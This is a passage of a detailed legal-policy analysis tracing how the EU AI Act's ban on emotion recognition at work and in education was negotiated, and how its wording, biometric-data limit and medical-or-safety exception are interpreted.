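The most authoritative criticism came within two months, from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. Both had to give the Commission an opinion on the proposal. Their *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) warned that Article 5 risked "paying lip service" to European values because its conditions narrowed the bans so much that they might mean nothing in practice.

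The two regulators reversed the Commission's approach to emotion recognition. They called using AI to infer a person's emotions "highly undesirable" and said the law should prohibit it except in well-specified health or research cases, with safeguards. One example was patients for whom emotion recognition is important. The opinion's executive summary leaves out these exceptions, so anyone who read only the summary would have thought the regulators wanted an absolute ban. The recommendation takes up a single paragraph and gives no separate argument for treating emotions this way, so its weight came from the regulators' authority.

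The EDPB and EDPS also recommended prohibiting AI systems "whose scientific validity is not proven", citing the polygraph entry in Annex III. A ban drafted this way would depend on evidence, so a vendor could escape it by producing a good enough validation study. It would have been a better fit than a list of settings for the argument that emotion recognition should be banned because it is inaccurate, but someone would have had to decide what counts as proof.

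The two bodies also wanted a general ban on automated recognition of human features, including faces, gait, voices and keystrokes, in publicly accessible spaces. They argued that identifying people after the event is not always less intrusive than doing it live, and that a private security firm's cameras threaten privacy as much as police cameras do. They also asked for bans on using biometrics to sort people into groups such as ethnicity or political orientation, on police predictions of individual offending, and on social scoring by private companies as well as public authorities. The 2024 Act contains versions of these three bans, with more conditions than the regulators proposed.

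Academic lawyers concentrated on how the bans would work. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) objected to the requirement of harm in the two bans on manipulation, because harm can build up gradually without any single event a victim could point to. They said the Commission's examples bordered on the fantastical; one was an inaudible sound that made lorry drivers work longer than was safe. They suggested that a cynic might think the Commission cared more about the bans' rhetorical value than their practical effect.

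They also identified a problem that applies to emotion recognition. One company may classify people by emotion while another uses the classification harmfully. Suppose a vendor scores employees' anger and an employer uses the scores to choose whom to dismiss. If the ban requires harm, the vendor can say it only supplied a score, and the employer can say the score was one factor among many. A ban on making the inference avoids this dispute. The EU's eventual ban on emotion recognition has no harm test, so an employer breaches it by using the software to infer employees' emotions, even if no one is harmed.

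Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius saw another way round the bans on manipulation, which covered systems "intended" to distort behaviour. Few vendors would admit to that intention, and they could sell a general-purpose system for the customer to reconfigure. The two wrote this more than a year before large language models made such systems common.

Civil society organisations pressed for more prohibitions throughout 2021. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe's *Recommendations on the Commission's AI Regulation Proposal* (2021) discussed emotion recognition under the heading "Limited risk systems (supposedly)". European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, took up the regulators' call for a general ban on automated recognition of human features in its *Submission to European Commission adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). Access Now's *Uses of AI in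 migration and border control* (2022) proposed amendments that would prohibit AI polygraphs and similar tools in migration. This ban would apply to one named setting, where the Commission had already acknowledged a high risk.

### The Council's answer

The governments moved slowly and in a different direction. According to the Council of the EU, the country chairing its meetings asked the others in October 2021 for written comments on the first 29 articles, and 18 replied. Some governments had wanted to exclude the police from the law altogether. Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas report that several states suggested a separate law on AI in policing but found little support. Zarkadoulas attended a meeting of justice ministers in June 2021.

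The Council's position, agreed in December 2022, did not ban emotion recognition in any setting. It extended the definition of law enforcement to organisations acting on the authorities' behalf, so that a police force could not avoid the high-risk requirements by hiring a contractor. The final Act kept this wider definition. The Council also removed the duty to inform people when emotion recognition was used to detect, prevent or investigate crime.

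The reason given for the Council's exception was that suspects who knew about the software might change their behaviour and make it useless. This is plausible, but it weakens the case for the technology. If people can defeat a detector by controlling their expressions, those with the most to hide have the strongest motive to learn how. The exception would also have kept innocent people from finding out that police had assessed their emotions, which they would need to know to challenge a mistake.

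### Parliament's four settings

In May 2023 Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees approved a much longer list of prohibited practices. Computer Weekly reported that the list included emotion recognition in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and educational institutions. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

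Members also voted to ban real-time remote biometric identification in public, dropping the Commission's exceptions for the police. Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position* records that they rejected amendments on this from the centre-right European People's Party. Pingen's *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* lists two more bans, one on sorting people by sensitive traits such as ethnicity or religion, and one on identifying people from recordings unless a court authorised it to prosecute a serious crime. ECNL's *Big win for fundamental rights* (2023) welcomed the vote but pointed to remaining loopholes.

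The critics' influence on this outcome is hard to determine. Parliament's bans resemble several of the regulators' recommendations, but the Council had access to the same joint opinion for eighteen months and left emotion recognition legal. Members of Parliament also changed the regulators' wording, replacing a ban that had exceptions with a list of settings where the ban applies.

Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas argued that Parliament had made a serious mistake because police would lose tools for preventing terrorism, protecting victims and finding missing children. Their concrete examples, such as searching recorded footage for a suspect, involve identifying people. They give no case in which reading emotions stopped a crime, so their argument is much stronger against Parliament's limits on facial recognition than against its ban on emotion recognition.

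### Banning a technique or banning it in a setting

The successive positions differ in what they would do about emotion recognition and in where they would do it.

| Date | Body | Rule on emotion recognition | Settings covered | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | EESC | Ban on widespread use | All | None named |
| April 2021 | Commission | No ban; duty to inform people, plus high-risk requirements in some settings | All for the duty to inform; police and migration for the high-risk requirements | None to the duty to inform |
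| June 2021 | EDPB and EDPS | Ban | All | Health and research, with safeguards |
| December 2022 | Council | No ban; largely the Commission's rules | As in the Commission's text, with police contractors added | No duty to inform people when detecting, preventing or investigating crime |
| June 2023 | Parliament | Ban | Law enforcement, border management, workplaces, education | None |

The regulators' version bans every use of the technology except for certain purposes, so it covers uses that nobody had thought of in 2021. Parliament's version bans the technology only in four settings, so its drafters had to foresee where it would do harm. A supermarket that reads its customers' faces, a landlord who uses the technology to screen tenants, or an insurer that analyses claimants' voices would break the regulators' rule but not Parliament's.

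Parliament's text was weaker than the regulators' in some ways but stricter in others. If an occupational physician used the software to look for signs of distress in employees, the regulators' health exception might well allow it, provided that the safeguards were good enough. Parliament's ban would not, because the employees are at work. A hospital that used the same software on its patients would need an exception under the regulators' rule but not under Parliament's, since patients are neither employees nor students there. A ban by setting therefore avoids many of the exceptions that a ban on the technique needs, but it still badly needs exceptions within the settings it names.

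To ban a technique everywhere, legislators must show that it is unacceptable in general, or that its legitimate uses are few enough to list. A ban by setting is probably easier to pass, because legislators need to show only that the named settings are special, and companies that sell to other markets have less reason to fight it. But each setting needs its own justification, and an opponent can accept the principle while disputing a particular setting.

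Such a ban is also easy to narrow. If a general ban covers the police, a government that wants to exempt them has to write an explicit exception. With Parliament's list, it only has to delete two of the four settings, and what remains still reads like a complete rule. The final negotiation removed law enforcement and border management and added medical and safety exceptions, a result summarised in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. In 2021 the Commission had singled out police and migration as the places where emotion recognition was high-risk, and the ban survived only in the two settings it had not singled out.

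## Negotiating the exceptions: who lobbied for what, and what they got

By October 2023 the European Parliament and the Council had held three trilogues on the AI Act without settling which practices to prohibit. Parliament wanted to ban emotion recognition in policing, border management, workplaces and education, while the Council wanted no ban on it. Spain negotiated for the member states because it held the Council's rotating presidency. On 17 October it sent their ambassadors a note with possible compromises, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023).

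The presidency proposed a package in which the Council would accept some of Parliament's bans in a narrower form, and the uses taken off the banned list would become high-risk. The note gave two options for emotion recognition. One kept Parliament's four settings but limited the ban to specific uses, left out crowd screening, and made exceptions for medical and safety reasons (including detecting tiredness) and for other uses that might be beneficial. The other limited the ban to work and education, mentioned no exceptions, and left police and border use as high-risk.

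By 24 November the presidency had combined the two options, so Parliament would get the shorter list of settings from one and the main exceptions from the other. In a second note under the same title, the Council of the European Union (2023) set out a draft ban that covered only work and education, with an exception for medical or safety reasons. The presidency explained that the member states had "very limited flexibilities" on prohibitions.

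### What companies and campaigners asked for

DIGITALEUROPE is the trade association that Ursula Pachl blamed for the removal of "red lines" from the 2019 ethics guidelines. In its position paper *AI Act trilogues*, dated 16 October 2023, it called Parliament's ban on emotion recognition "overly broad" and wanted useful applications to be allowed under the high-risk rules. Its examples were monitoring pilots and drivers for fatigue, spotting aggression on public transport, and supporting staff who answer emergency calls. In its first note, dated the next day, the presidency suggested a safety exception that expressly included fatigue.

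The match is striking, but the paper can hardly have caused the exception, because the presidency had finished consulting governments on 12 October. DIGITALEUROPE may have made the same points in private earlier, but the idea also had other sources. The EU's data protection regulators had proposed a health exception in 2021, and Parliament had exempted approved therapies from two of its other bans. DIGITALEUROPE asked for that therapy exemption to cover everything EU law counts as a medical purpose, including diagnosis and prevention. The final ban on emotion recognition has an exception for "medical" reasons, which sounds wider than therapy but does not refer to the law on medical devices.

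Other trade associations worried more about biometric categorisation, the sorting of people into groups by their bodily features. DOT Europe's *Open Letter AI Act Trilogues* (2023) complained that politicians had drafted broad bans with the police in mind and overlooked low-risk consumer technology. Twelve associations repeated the point on 30 November in AFNUM's *Industry urges further discussion on biometric categorization in the EU AI Act* (2023). Their examples included trying on clothes virtually, recommending videos suitable for a viewer's age, and describing nearby people to users with impaired vision. They argued that legislators should restrict applications rather than a whole technology.

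The associations got much of what they wanted on biometric categorisation. The final ban covers only systems that infer listed sensitive traits, such as race or religion. The Act's definition of biometric categorisation also excludes features that are ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. One example in the recitals is a filter that lets people preview a product on themselves.

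Campaigners wanted broader bans. Statewatch's *EU civil society calls for rights to be prioritised* lists their demands for the trilogues, including a complete ban on emotion recognition, no blanket exemption for national security, and an end to loopholes for the police. In a letter about the 24 October trilogue, Amnesty International (2023) urged Parliament's lead negotiators to defend the bans Parliament had voted for.

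That letter also defended a ban on exports, which got less attention. Parliament had wanted the law to apply to EU companies that sell prohibited systems abroad. The presidency deleted this provision from its November draft, and the final Act does not contain it. A European company may therefore build software that scores workers' emotions and sell it to employers elsewhere, as long as nobody uses it or its output in the EU.

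The consumer organisation BEUC regretted that Parliament had not proposed to ban emotion recognition on consumers, and asked for these uses to be classified as at least high-risk. It got this when the presidency's package moved emotion recognition outside work and education onto the high-risk list. Parliament already supported that classification, which made BEUC's request easier to win.

### What governments said in private

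Much of what the public knows about individual governments' positions comes from Investigate Europe, a group of journalists who analysed more than 100 documents from the ambassadors' meetings and published their findings shortly before the prohibitions took effect in February 2025. The documents record what governments asked for and when, so the requests can be compared with the presidency's drafts.

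France's best-documented request concerned national security. On 18 November 2022 its representative said that the exclusion of security and defence from the law "must be maintained at all costs". The word "maintained" suggests that France was defending an exclusion already in the draft. Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later supported France. The Council adopted a position with a broad exclusion less than three weeks after the French statement. An anonymous source in Parliament told journalists that the battle over this clause was one of the toughest, "and we lost it".

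On 15 November 2023 France also warned that if the EU did not permit wider use of the technologies, companies might move to regions that disregarded fundamental rights. This is a weak argument against a ban on use, because a vendor that moved abroad still could not sell emotion recognition to a French employer for monitoring staff morale.

Investigate Europe reports that on 29 November 2023 Denmark's ambassador called for any ban to be proportionate and limited to cases with "a risk of discrimination". The Dutch, Portuguese and Slovak governments largely agreed, and objected to extending prohibitions to law enforcement. But the presidency had suggested in October that police and border authorities be allowed to keep using emotion recognition, and had exempted them in its draft of 24 November, so the four governments were supporting a choice it had already made. Denmark's condition, which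 the Act does not contain, would have changed the ban much more. It would have let an employer monitor everyone's emotions as long as the software treated no group worse than another.

In another request on 24 November, about biometric categorisation, France said it was "very important" that police could search for someone who expressed a religious belief or political opinion, for example by wearing a badge, if that person was involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. Investigate Europe calls France a driving force behind the exception for police, but the presidency had already proposed in October to allow such categorisation where the trait was directly linked to a specific crime or threat. A badge is not a bodily feature, so using software to look for one may not count as biometric categorisation.

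Spain's influence is easier to trace. In October 2023 its ambassador called predictive policing, the use of software to forecast crime, "an important tool for the effective work of law enforcement". The Spanish presidency used almost the same words in a note that month to justify narrowing Parliament's ban. A presidency is supposed to broker a deal between governments, but Spain, which was drafting the compromise, used such software itself. Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland also argued against a complete ban a month later.

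Greece wanted prisons and border zones explicitly excluded from the limits on live biometric identification, which mostly means live facial recognition. It got this in a recital, under which "publicly accessible spaces", the only places where the limits apply, should not include prisons or border control.

### The final trilogue

The fifth trilogue began on Wednesday 6 December 2023. According to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions, Europe’s co-legislators are pulling out*, the first session lasted 22 hours and produced a provisional agreement on general-purpose models. Negotiators had still not settled the prohibitions on Friday, which they spent moving between technical meetings and separate rooms. An official who was there told Investigate Europe that the negotiators had started on the prohibitions at six in the morning, exhausted after a night of talks.

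Much of the argument was about the police. Fortune (2023) described live biometric identification as the trickiest point, and the European Commission (2023) said negotiators had spent a lot of time balancing law enforcement against fundamental rights. Agence Europe reported that the Council was willing to make concessions on the prohibitions but wanted to make as few as possible on security.

During the talks, the Council proposed a text headed "Prohibitions – final deal", which later leaked. Henning published it in full in *The Member States’ Wish List* on the German news site Netzpolitik. The proposal limited the emotion-recognition ban to work and education and kept the exception for medical or safety reasons.

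Parliament's negotiators disagreed about how to respond to the Council's demands. Dragoș Tudorache, one of its two lead negotiators, had demanded "a hard ban" on biometric identification in public places, according to Biometric Update's *AI Act exemptions, cut-outs and broad mandates top issues late in bill’s*. Henning, citing the news outlet Euractiv, reports that Tudorache nevertheless supported the Council's demands for a time. So did Iratxe García Pérez, who led the Social Democrats in Parliament and whose party governed Spain. Brando Benifei, the other lead negotiator and also a Social Democrat, opposed them. Parliament's side eventually agreed on counter-demands with more prohibitions.

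The bargaining is unusually easy to trace in the list of crimes for which police may use live facial recognition. The Commission proposed 32 types of crime in 2021. The presidency suggested 16 in October 2023 and cut the list to 13 in its draft of 24 November. At the ambassadors' meeting late that month, France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary pushed for a longer list. The leaked December offer contained 19 crimes. Of the six additions, the final Act kept environmental crime, armed robbery and sabotage, and dropped computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods, leaving 16.

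This is better evidence of influence than DIGITALEUROPE's paper, because the governments asked for a specific change, the change followed within about ten days, and the presidency needed their votes. Another explanation is possible, though, because a negotiator who expects to make concessions may add items to give away, and the two sides did split the six additions equally.

On 8 December, while talks continued, 70 organisations and 34 individuals published Amnesty International's *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023). The signatories, who included Access Now and EDRi, objected to AI lie detectors in policing and migration, biometric mass surveillance, the national security exemption, exports of banned systems, and secrecy for police and migration authorities. They did not mention the medical and safety exception to the ban at work and in education, although it was already in the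 Council's offer.

The two sides reached a deal shortly before midnight that day. Access Now criticised the exception only afterwards, calling it "a gaping loophole" in *Human rights protections…with exceptions*. Its example was software that supposedly detects aggression and labels images of Black men as more aggressive than images of white men. A school might call this software a safety measure. Campaigners may have raised the issue privately before the deal, but in public they had concentrated on the police. That was reasonable, since police can arrest people, but it left the exception with fewer critics when negotiators could most easily have narrowed it.

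Officials then turned the political deal into a legal text. The ambassadors approved it on 2 February 2024, with few last-minute changes, according to a source quoted in Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*.

### What Parliament and the Council got

The table compares the two institutions' demands with the Act. "Supply" stands for placing a system on the market or putting it into service.

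| Practice | What Parliament wanted (June 2023) | What the Council wanted | What the Act contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | Ban on supply and use in policing, border management, workplaces and education | 2022: no ban. December 2023: ban on use at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Ban on supply and use at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons; other uses high-risk |
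| Biometric categorisation | Ban on sorting people by sensitive or protected traits, except for approved therapy with consent | 2022: no ban. December 2023: ban on use for listed traits, unless a trait has a direct link to a specific crime or threat | Ban on supply and use for listed traits; does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, or categorising biometric data in law enforcement |
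| Predictive policing | Ban on assessing the risk that people or groups will offend, based on profiles, traits, location or past crimes | 2022: no ban. December 2023: ban on putting a person under investigation solely because of a system's prediction | Ban on predicting that a person will offend based solely on a profile or personality traits; systems that support certain human assessments stay legal |
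| Live facial recognition in public | Complete ban, for all users | 2022: ban for police, with broad exceptions. December 2023: narrower exceptions, 19 crimes, approval by a judge | Ban for police, with three exceptions, 16 crimes, and approval by a court or independent authority |
| National security | No exclusion beyond the Commission's one for military systems | 2022: exclude military, defence and national security activities. December 2023: exclude military and defence systems, and preserve states' powers over national security | Excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and preserves states' powers over national security |

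The emotion-recognition clause in the Act is nearly identical to the one in the Council's leaked offer. It even keeps a clumsy phrase about use "intended to be put in place or into the market" for the permitted reasons. The main difference is that the Council offered to ban only the use of such systems, while the enacted wording, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, also covers placing them on the market and putting them into service "for this specific purpose".

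Under the Council's version, a company could have marketed software for detecting employees' morale without breaking the ban, and authorities would have had to find each employer who used it. The final version lets them act against the seller as well. The Council's December offer left sellers out, although Parliament's position and the November draft from the presidency, the Council's own negotiator, had both covered them. It is unclear whether the governments wanted sellers exempted or were creating a concession to trade in the negotiations.

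The negotiations changed what "solely" means in the ban on predictive policing. In the November draft and the December offer, it described how police relied on the software, so a police force could have avoided the ban by having an officer review each prediction. In the Act, it describes what the prediction is based on, namely a person's profile or personality traits. An officer's approval does not make such a prediction lawful, because the exception for human assessments, as worded in *Article 5 Prohibited AI practices*, still requires verifiable facts. Investigate Europe's summary, that the systems are allowed as long as humans oversee them, therefore overstates what the Act allows police to do.

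The Council got more on national security than it had asked for in the leaked offer. The offer would have excluded systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes and preserved governments' powers over national security in a separate sentence. The Act's exclusion also covers national security, wording that the Council had sought in 2022 and Parliament was still refusing in November 2023.

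In January 2024, the presidency told the ambassadors in a further note under the same title (Council of the European Union, 2024) that the deal preserved all the exceptions for law enforcement in the Council's revised mandate. In return, the Council had agreed that data protection authorities, or bodies that meet similar conditions, would supervise the police's high-risk systems. The presidency had a reason to present the deal as a success, because it wanted the ambassadors to approve it. Campaigners had the opposite incentive, but they agreed that the Council had won on policing. EDRi credited Parliament with fighting hard to limit the damage and called the overall package on biometric surveillance "at best lukewarm".

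Governments conceded most readily when the burden would fall mainly on others. They objected little to banning the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet, and they accepted the emotion-recognition ban for employers and schools while keeping the technology available to police and border guards. This explanation fits the evidence better than the idea that companies wrote the exceptions. Companies got the safety exception they had asked for but also became subject to a ban that the Council had opposed a year earlier, while the police got almost everything that governments had demanded for them.

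### How an exception can empty a ban

Some of the carve-outs that came out of these talks exempt a particular actor, some exempt a purpose, and some allow a practice once a procedure has been followed. Others depend on a single limiting word. Someone who wants to evade the ban has to do something different for each kind.

A carve-out by actor exempts everyone in a category from the ban, whatever they do with the technology. It weakens the ban most when the exempt actors are the main users. For example, a ban on AI lie detectors that exempted police and border guards would prohibit very little. The ban on emotion recognition still matters despite such an exemption because employers and schools also buy the technology. It also applies to the police as an employer, so a police force may analyse a suspect's face for signs of anger but needs a medical or safety reason to analyse the face of the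 officer asking the questions.

The national security exclusion can also cover private contractors, because it applies "regardless of the type of entity" that carries out the work. Investigate Europe warns that police could freely use AI to watch protests if they cited national security. But Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer quoted in the same article, says that an exception in the Act does not make a practice legal, because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches the ethics of AI in Brussels, points out that oversight usually begins only after the violation. Both can be right, since a court may rule against the surveillance only after it has deterred people from protesting.

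Limiting words are easy to overlook, but they can narrow both bans and exceptions. A vendor whose software predicts crime "solely" from personality traits can add another source, such as witness reports, and argue that the ban no longer applies. The regulator then has the much harder task of showing that the addition makes no real difference to the prediction. The national security exclusion covers systems used "exclusively" for its purposes, so a camera network that police also use to catch shoplifters should not qualify.

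Requiring approval for exceptions makes a ban more like a licensing system. Police may use live facial recognition for the permitted purposes once a court or an independent authority has approved it. In an emergency they may start first and request approval within 24 hours; the Council had offered 48. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the results. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible, called this "a full ban" with only three exceptions, and Access Now replied that it was a guidebook for using the technology. How often courts and authorities refuse requests mostly determines which description is more accurate. They could approve every request without breaking any rule that a regulator could easily check.

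Procedures do have two advantages for anyone trying to limit a practice. They leave records, and the Act requires annual reports on the use of live facial recognition, so outsiders may learn how often police rely on it. The exception also requires a national law allowing police to use the technology, so the ban has no exceptions in a country that hasn't passed one.

Exceptions based on purpose, such as the one for medical and safety reasons in the emotion-recognition ban, depend on a stated reason, which is easy to change. An employer that wants to know which workers are unhappy can say it is buying the software to prevent accidents or burnout, and the manager may see the same scores. Authorities can check how the employer uses the scores, but only after they identify the employer. The negotiators attached no procedure to this exception. The Act does not require anyone to approve an employer's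 safety reason before the employer switches the software on, whereas police need approval before they search a crowd for a murder suspect.

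## Wording the ban: emotions, biometric data, workplaces, and the medical and safety exception

Article 5(1)(f) of the Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, bans supplying or using AI "to infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education. The clause describes these settings as "the areas of workplace and education institutions" and makes an exception for "medical or safety reasons". The summary of the 2026 amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists no change to this clause.

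Article 3(39) of the Act defines an "emotion recognition system", and the high-risk and transparency rules rely on that term. The legislators could have used it in the ban too, but they wrote a separate description that does not match the definition.

| | Definition in Article 3(39) | Ban in Article 5(1)(f) | Commission's reading of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Identifies or infers | Infers | Identifies or infers |
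| What it finds | Emotions or intentions | Emotions | Emotions or intentions |
| What it works from | Biometric data | Not stated | Biometric data |
| Where | Anywhere | Workplace and education institutions | The same, including applicants |

In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission deals with the mismatch by reading the definition into the ban "for consistency reasons". This widens the ban in two respects but also limits it to biometric data. A company that rejects the Commission's approach to escape the wider parts therefore risks losing that limit.

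The Dutch data protection authority, which asked for comments on the ban in October 2024, also reads it as covering the identification and inference of emotions and intentions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. These readings were still untested in early 2026. The Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any enforcement of the prohibitions a year after they took effect.

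### "Infer", without "identify" or "intentions"

The European Commission says that software identifies an emotion when it compares a voice or face directly with an emotion programmed into it, and infers one when it deduces the emotion by its own analysis, as machine-learning systems do. Read literally, the ban on inferring emotions would allow an employer to use a crude detector with a stored template of an angry face but not a better one that had learned from data, a distinction with no obvious purpose.

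The Commission argues that inferring "generally encompasses identifying as a prerequisite". But even if every inference includes an identification, a ban on inferring covers software that does both, not software that stops at identifying. Recital 44 better supports applying the ban to identification, because the legislators wrote there of systems "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions".

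That phrase also affects whether the ban covers intentions. The Future of Privacy Forum doubts that it does, partly because it mistakenly believes Recital 44 does not mention them. But the recital's closing sentences, which state what the law should prohibit, refer only to detecting people's "emotional state", as the Future of Life Institute's copy shows. The legislators also wrote "emotions or intentions" in Article 3 and only "emotions" in Article 5, which could look deliberate. The law firm Freshfields follows the Commission and includes intentions. A company facing a fine would argue that a prohibition covers only what its text states, and a court could agree.

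The Act also does not define "intention". The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that emotions are reactions to a situation, whereas an intention concerns what the person will do next. The Commission's examples of emotion recognition include software that infers a student is furious and about to become violent. Inferring the fury would be enough to bring that software within the ban, so the example does not settle whether software that only predicted violence would be banned too.

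### What counts as an emotion

Recital 18 gives eleven examples of emotions, including happiness, anger, shame and satisfaction. The European Commission treats the list as non-exhaustive and reads "emotion" broadly, so a vendor cannot avoid the ban by reporting an "angry attitude" instead of anger. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that emotions are not distinguished from moods, so it is unclear whether the ban covers mood detection.

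The ban applies only if the emotion belongs to "a natural person". In the Commission's view, a system that measures the general noise and mood at a stadium is not banned, because it infers nothing about any particular person, but software that analyses faces and voices on video calls to report a hybrid team's emotional tone is. The difference seems to be that the team software has to infer individuals' emotions to produce its group result.

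Recital 18 excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from what counts as emotion. Software that detects a pilot's tiredness therefore infers no emotion, and its operator does not need the safety exception. According to the Commission, an employer who relies on the exception may not use the data for anything else. But an employer who measures only fatigue is outside the ban and could use drivers' fatigue scores in their appraisals without breaching point (f), although data protection law would still apply.

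Physical states such as tiredness and pain are hard to distinguish from emotions, the Future of Privacy Forum notes, because they produce expressions that resemble emotions. Some engineers deliberately infer emotions to detect physical states. In 2026, Budzan and Wyżgolik proposed a driver-fatigue detector that combines measurements of the eyes, mouth and head with a neural network that classifies facial emotions. They explain that measuring eye closure alone can cause false alarms when a driver smiles or speaks. Although their system reports fatigue, it infers emotions to detect it, so an employer would need the safety exception to use it if the Commission's example of the hybrid team is a guide.

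The recital also excludes "the mere detection of readily apparent expressions, gestures or movements", unless someone uses them to identify or infer emotions. The Commission's example is a broadcaster that counts how often its newsreaders smile at the camera. The ban does cover software that concludes from a missing smile that an employee is unhappy. An employer who wants staff to look cheerful can therefore use software to monitor their smiles, as long as it draws no conclusion about how they feel. The ban does little about the emotional labour that worried the workers Roemmich and colleagues interviewed.

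EPIC expects companies to exploit this exclusion. It cites Retorio, which sells AI coaching for customer-service staff and says the AI Act does not cover its product because the software is only "checking facial expressions". EPIC says the software also suggests to employees what emotion others may see in their faces. EPIC asked the Dutch authority to apply the ban to any system that has the effect of identifying or inferring emotion.

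Retorio's distinction between expressions and feelings has some scientific merit. But the Commission's rule on attitudes covers a finding that somebody "is showing" anger, which describes a display rather than a feeling, so an authority has a good answer to a vendor who claims to report only appearances. Neither that rule nor EPIC's test would obviously cover the smile counter, because it reports no emotion, and only the manager who reads the count might infer one.

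### Biometric data, which the clause leaves out

The text of point (f), read alone, would ban software that infers anger from the words of an employee's emails. The European Commission excludes such text analysis by applying the limit to biometric data in the definition of an emotion recognition system, which Recital 44 also mentions. But the Commission counts the way a person types as biometric data, along with gait, voice, eye movements, heartbeat and electrical activity in the brain. An employer may therefore infer anger from the words an employee writes without breaching point (f), but not from the way the employee types.

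The EU's GDPR and AI Act both define biometric data as personal data that result from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The GDPR also requires that the data "allow or confirm the unique identification" of the person, which the AI Act does not.

A wristband that measures a warehouse worker's pulse produces personal data, because the employer knows who is wearing it, but the pulse need not be distinctive enough to identify anyone. Software that infers anxiety from those readings is using biometric data under the AI Act's definition, but may well not be under the GDPR's. The same is true of software that analyses a face for signs of anger without identifying the person. If the ban used the GDPR's definition, it would not cover many of the products the legislators had in mind.

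The Commission answers in a footnote that each law uses its own definition. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that this appears to disregard Recital 14 of the AI Act, which requires "biometric data" to be interpreted "in the light of" the GDPR's concept. The Commission has the better argument, because the binding definition omits the identification requirement, and a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot add a condition to it. Still, a vendor's lawyer would quote Recital 14, and could add that Hungary's data protection authority, in its Budapest Bank decision, did not explicitly class emotion data from voices as biometric.

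### Who is at work and who is at school

The clause names places, so read literally it might not protect a job applicant who takes a video interview at home. The European Commission reasons that the ban is meant to address unequal power, so it includes applicants but not customers. It also includes contractors, trainees, volunteers and workers on probation.

Recital 44 supports this with a looser phrase, "situations related to the workplace and education". According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Dutch authority reads the ban as covering working from home, distance learning, recruitment and applications to study. The Forum warns that "related to" could itself need case-by-case analysis.

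Education institutions include public and private ones at every level, whether they teach in person or online. The Commission expects them normally to be accredited and treats the power to issue certificates as a key feature. The ban does not cover a person who privately uses a language-learning app that reads emotions, but a school that requires its students to use the same app breaches it. Applicants have the same protection as students.

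The Commission also allows some uses that the clause does not exempt. A call centre may use emotion recognition for an employee's personal training if the results are not shared with the human resources department and cannot affect the employee's assessment or promotion. A school may use it in role-play, for example to train actors or teachers, if the results cannot affect their marks or certificates. These uses seem to meet every condition of the ban, and they serve neither a medical nor a safety purpose.

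The permissions are sensible, and they would cover software like the kind Michel Valstar defended, which trains doctors to show more empathy. But they follow from the ban's purpose rather than its wording, so an employer who relies on them is trusting non-binding guidance that conflicts with the text of the law.

### "For this specific purpose"

The words "for this specific purpose" follow "putting into service" and do not clearly apply to the other two acts, placing on the market and use. The ban on scraping faces from the internet uses the same words, and the European Commission applies them there to sales as well. On that reading, the scraping ban covers tools that a company supplies for untargeted scraping, but not every tool that somebody could use for it.

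In a footnote on emotion recognition, the Commission suggests that at the time of sale it is enough for the technology to be "capable of inferring emotions". That covers only the condition about what the software does, and the condition about the setting must still be met separately. Otherwise nobody could sell software for scoring customers' anger, because it can score employees' anger too, and the Commission plainly does not intend that. A vendor of voice analysis would therefore breach the ban by marketing the product for use on staff, but not by selling a product that could be used on them.

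An employer does not benefit from the phrase in this way, because the word "use" appears without the qualifying words. The problem is harder when emotion inference is a minor function of a product, and the Future of Privacy Forum considers that case unresolved.

### The medical and safety exception

The exception depends on intent, but its wording does not make clear whether the vendor's or the employer's intent counts. Recital 44 refers to systems "placed on the market strictly for medical or safety reasons", which points to the vendor's. The word "strictly" does not appear in the article itself.

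The European Commission reads the exception narrowly. Therapeutic use means using a medical device with a CE mark, which is the manufacturer's declaration that the product meets EU requirements. General monitoring of well-being or stress does not qualify, nor does measuring motivation or job satisfaction. Safety means protecting life and health, so a shop cannot scan its cashiers' faces for signs that they are stealing.

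The Commission accepts some tools that help people with autism, or that make work and education more accessible to people who are blind or deaf. It explains that such a tool could help an employee understand colleagues' emotions. The employee then has the medical reason, but the software infers the colleagues' emotions, and the Commission does not discuss what protection the colleagues get. It also leaves unclear whether the tool needs a CE mark.

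The safety exception can cover measuring stress where the stress creates a specific danger. An employer may measure stress or lack of concentration in someone who operates dangerous machines or handles dangerous chemicals, but may not use the results to assess that person's performance.

Even then, the Commission requires the use to be strictly necessary and proportionate, with limits on its duration, its scale and the people it covers. The employer must consider whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose, and may not use business needs to justify the system. The Commission suggests obtaining a written expert opinion on the particular use before it starts. Employers must also consult workers or their representatives where employment law requires it. This guidance supplies part of the procedure that the negotiators left out, but it is not binding.

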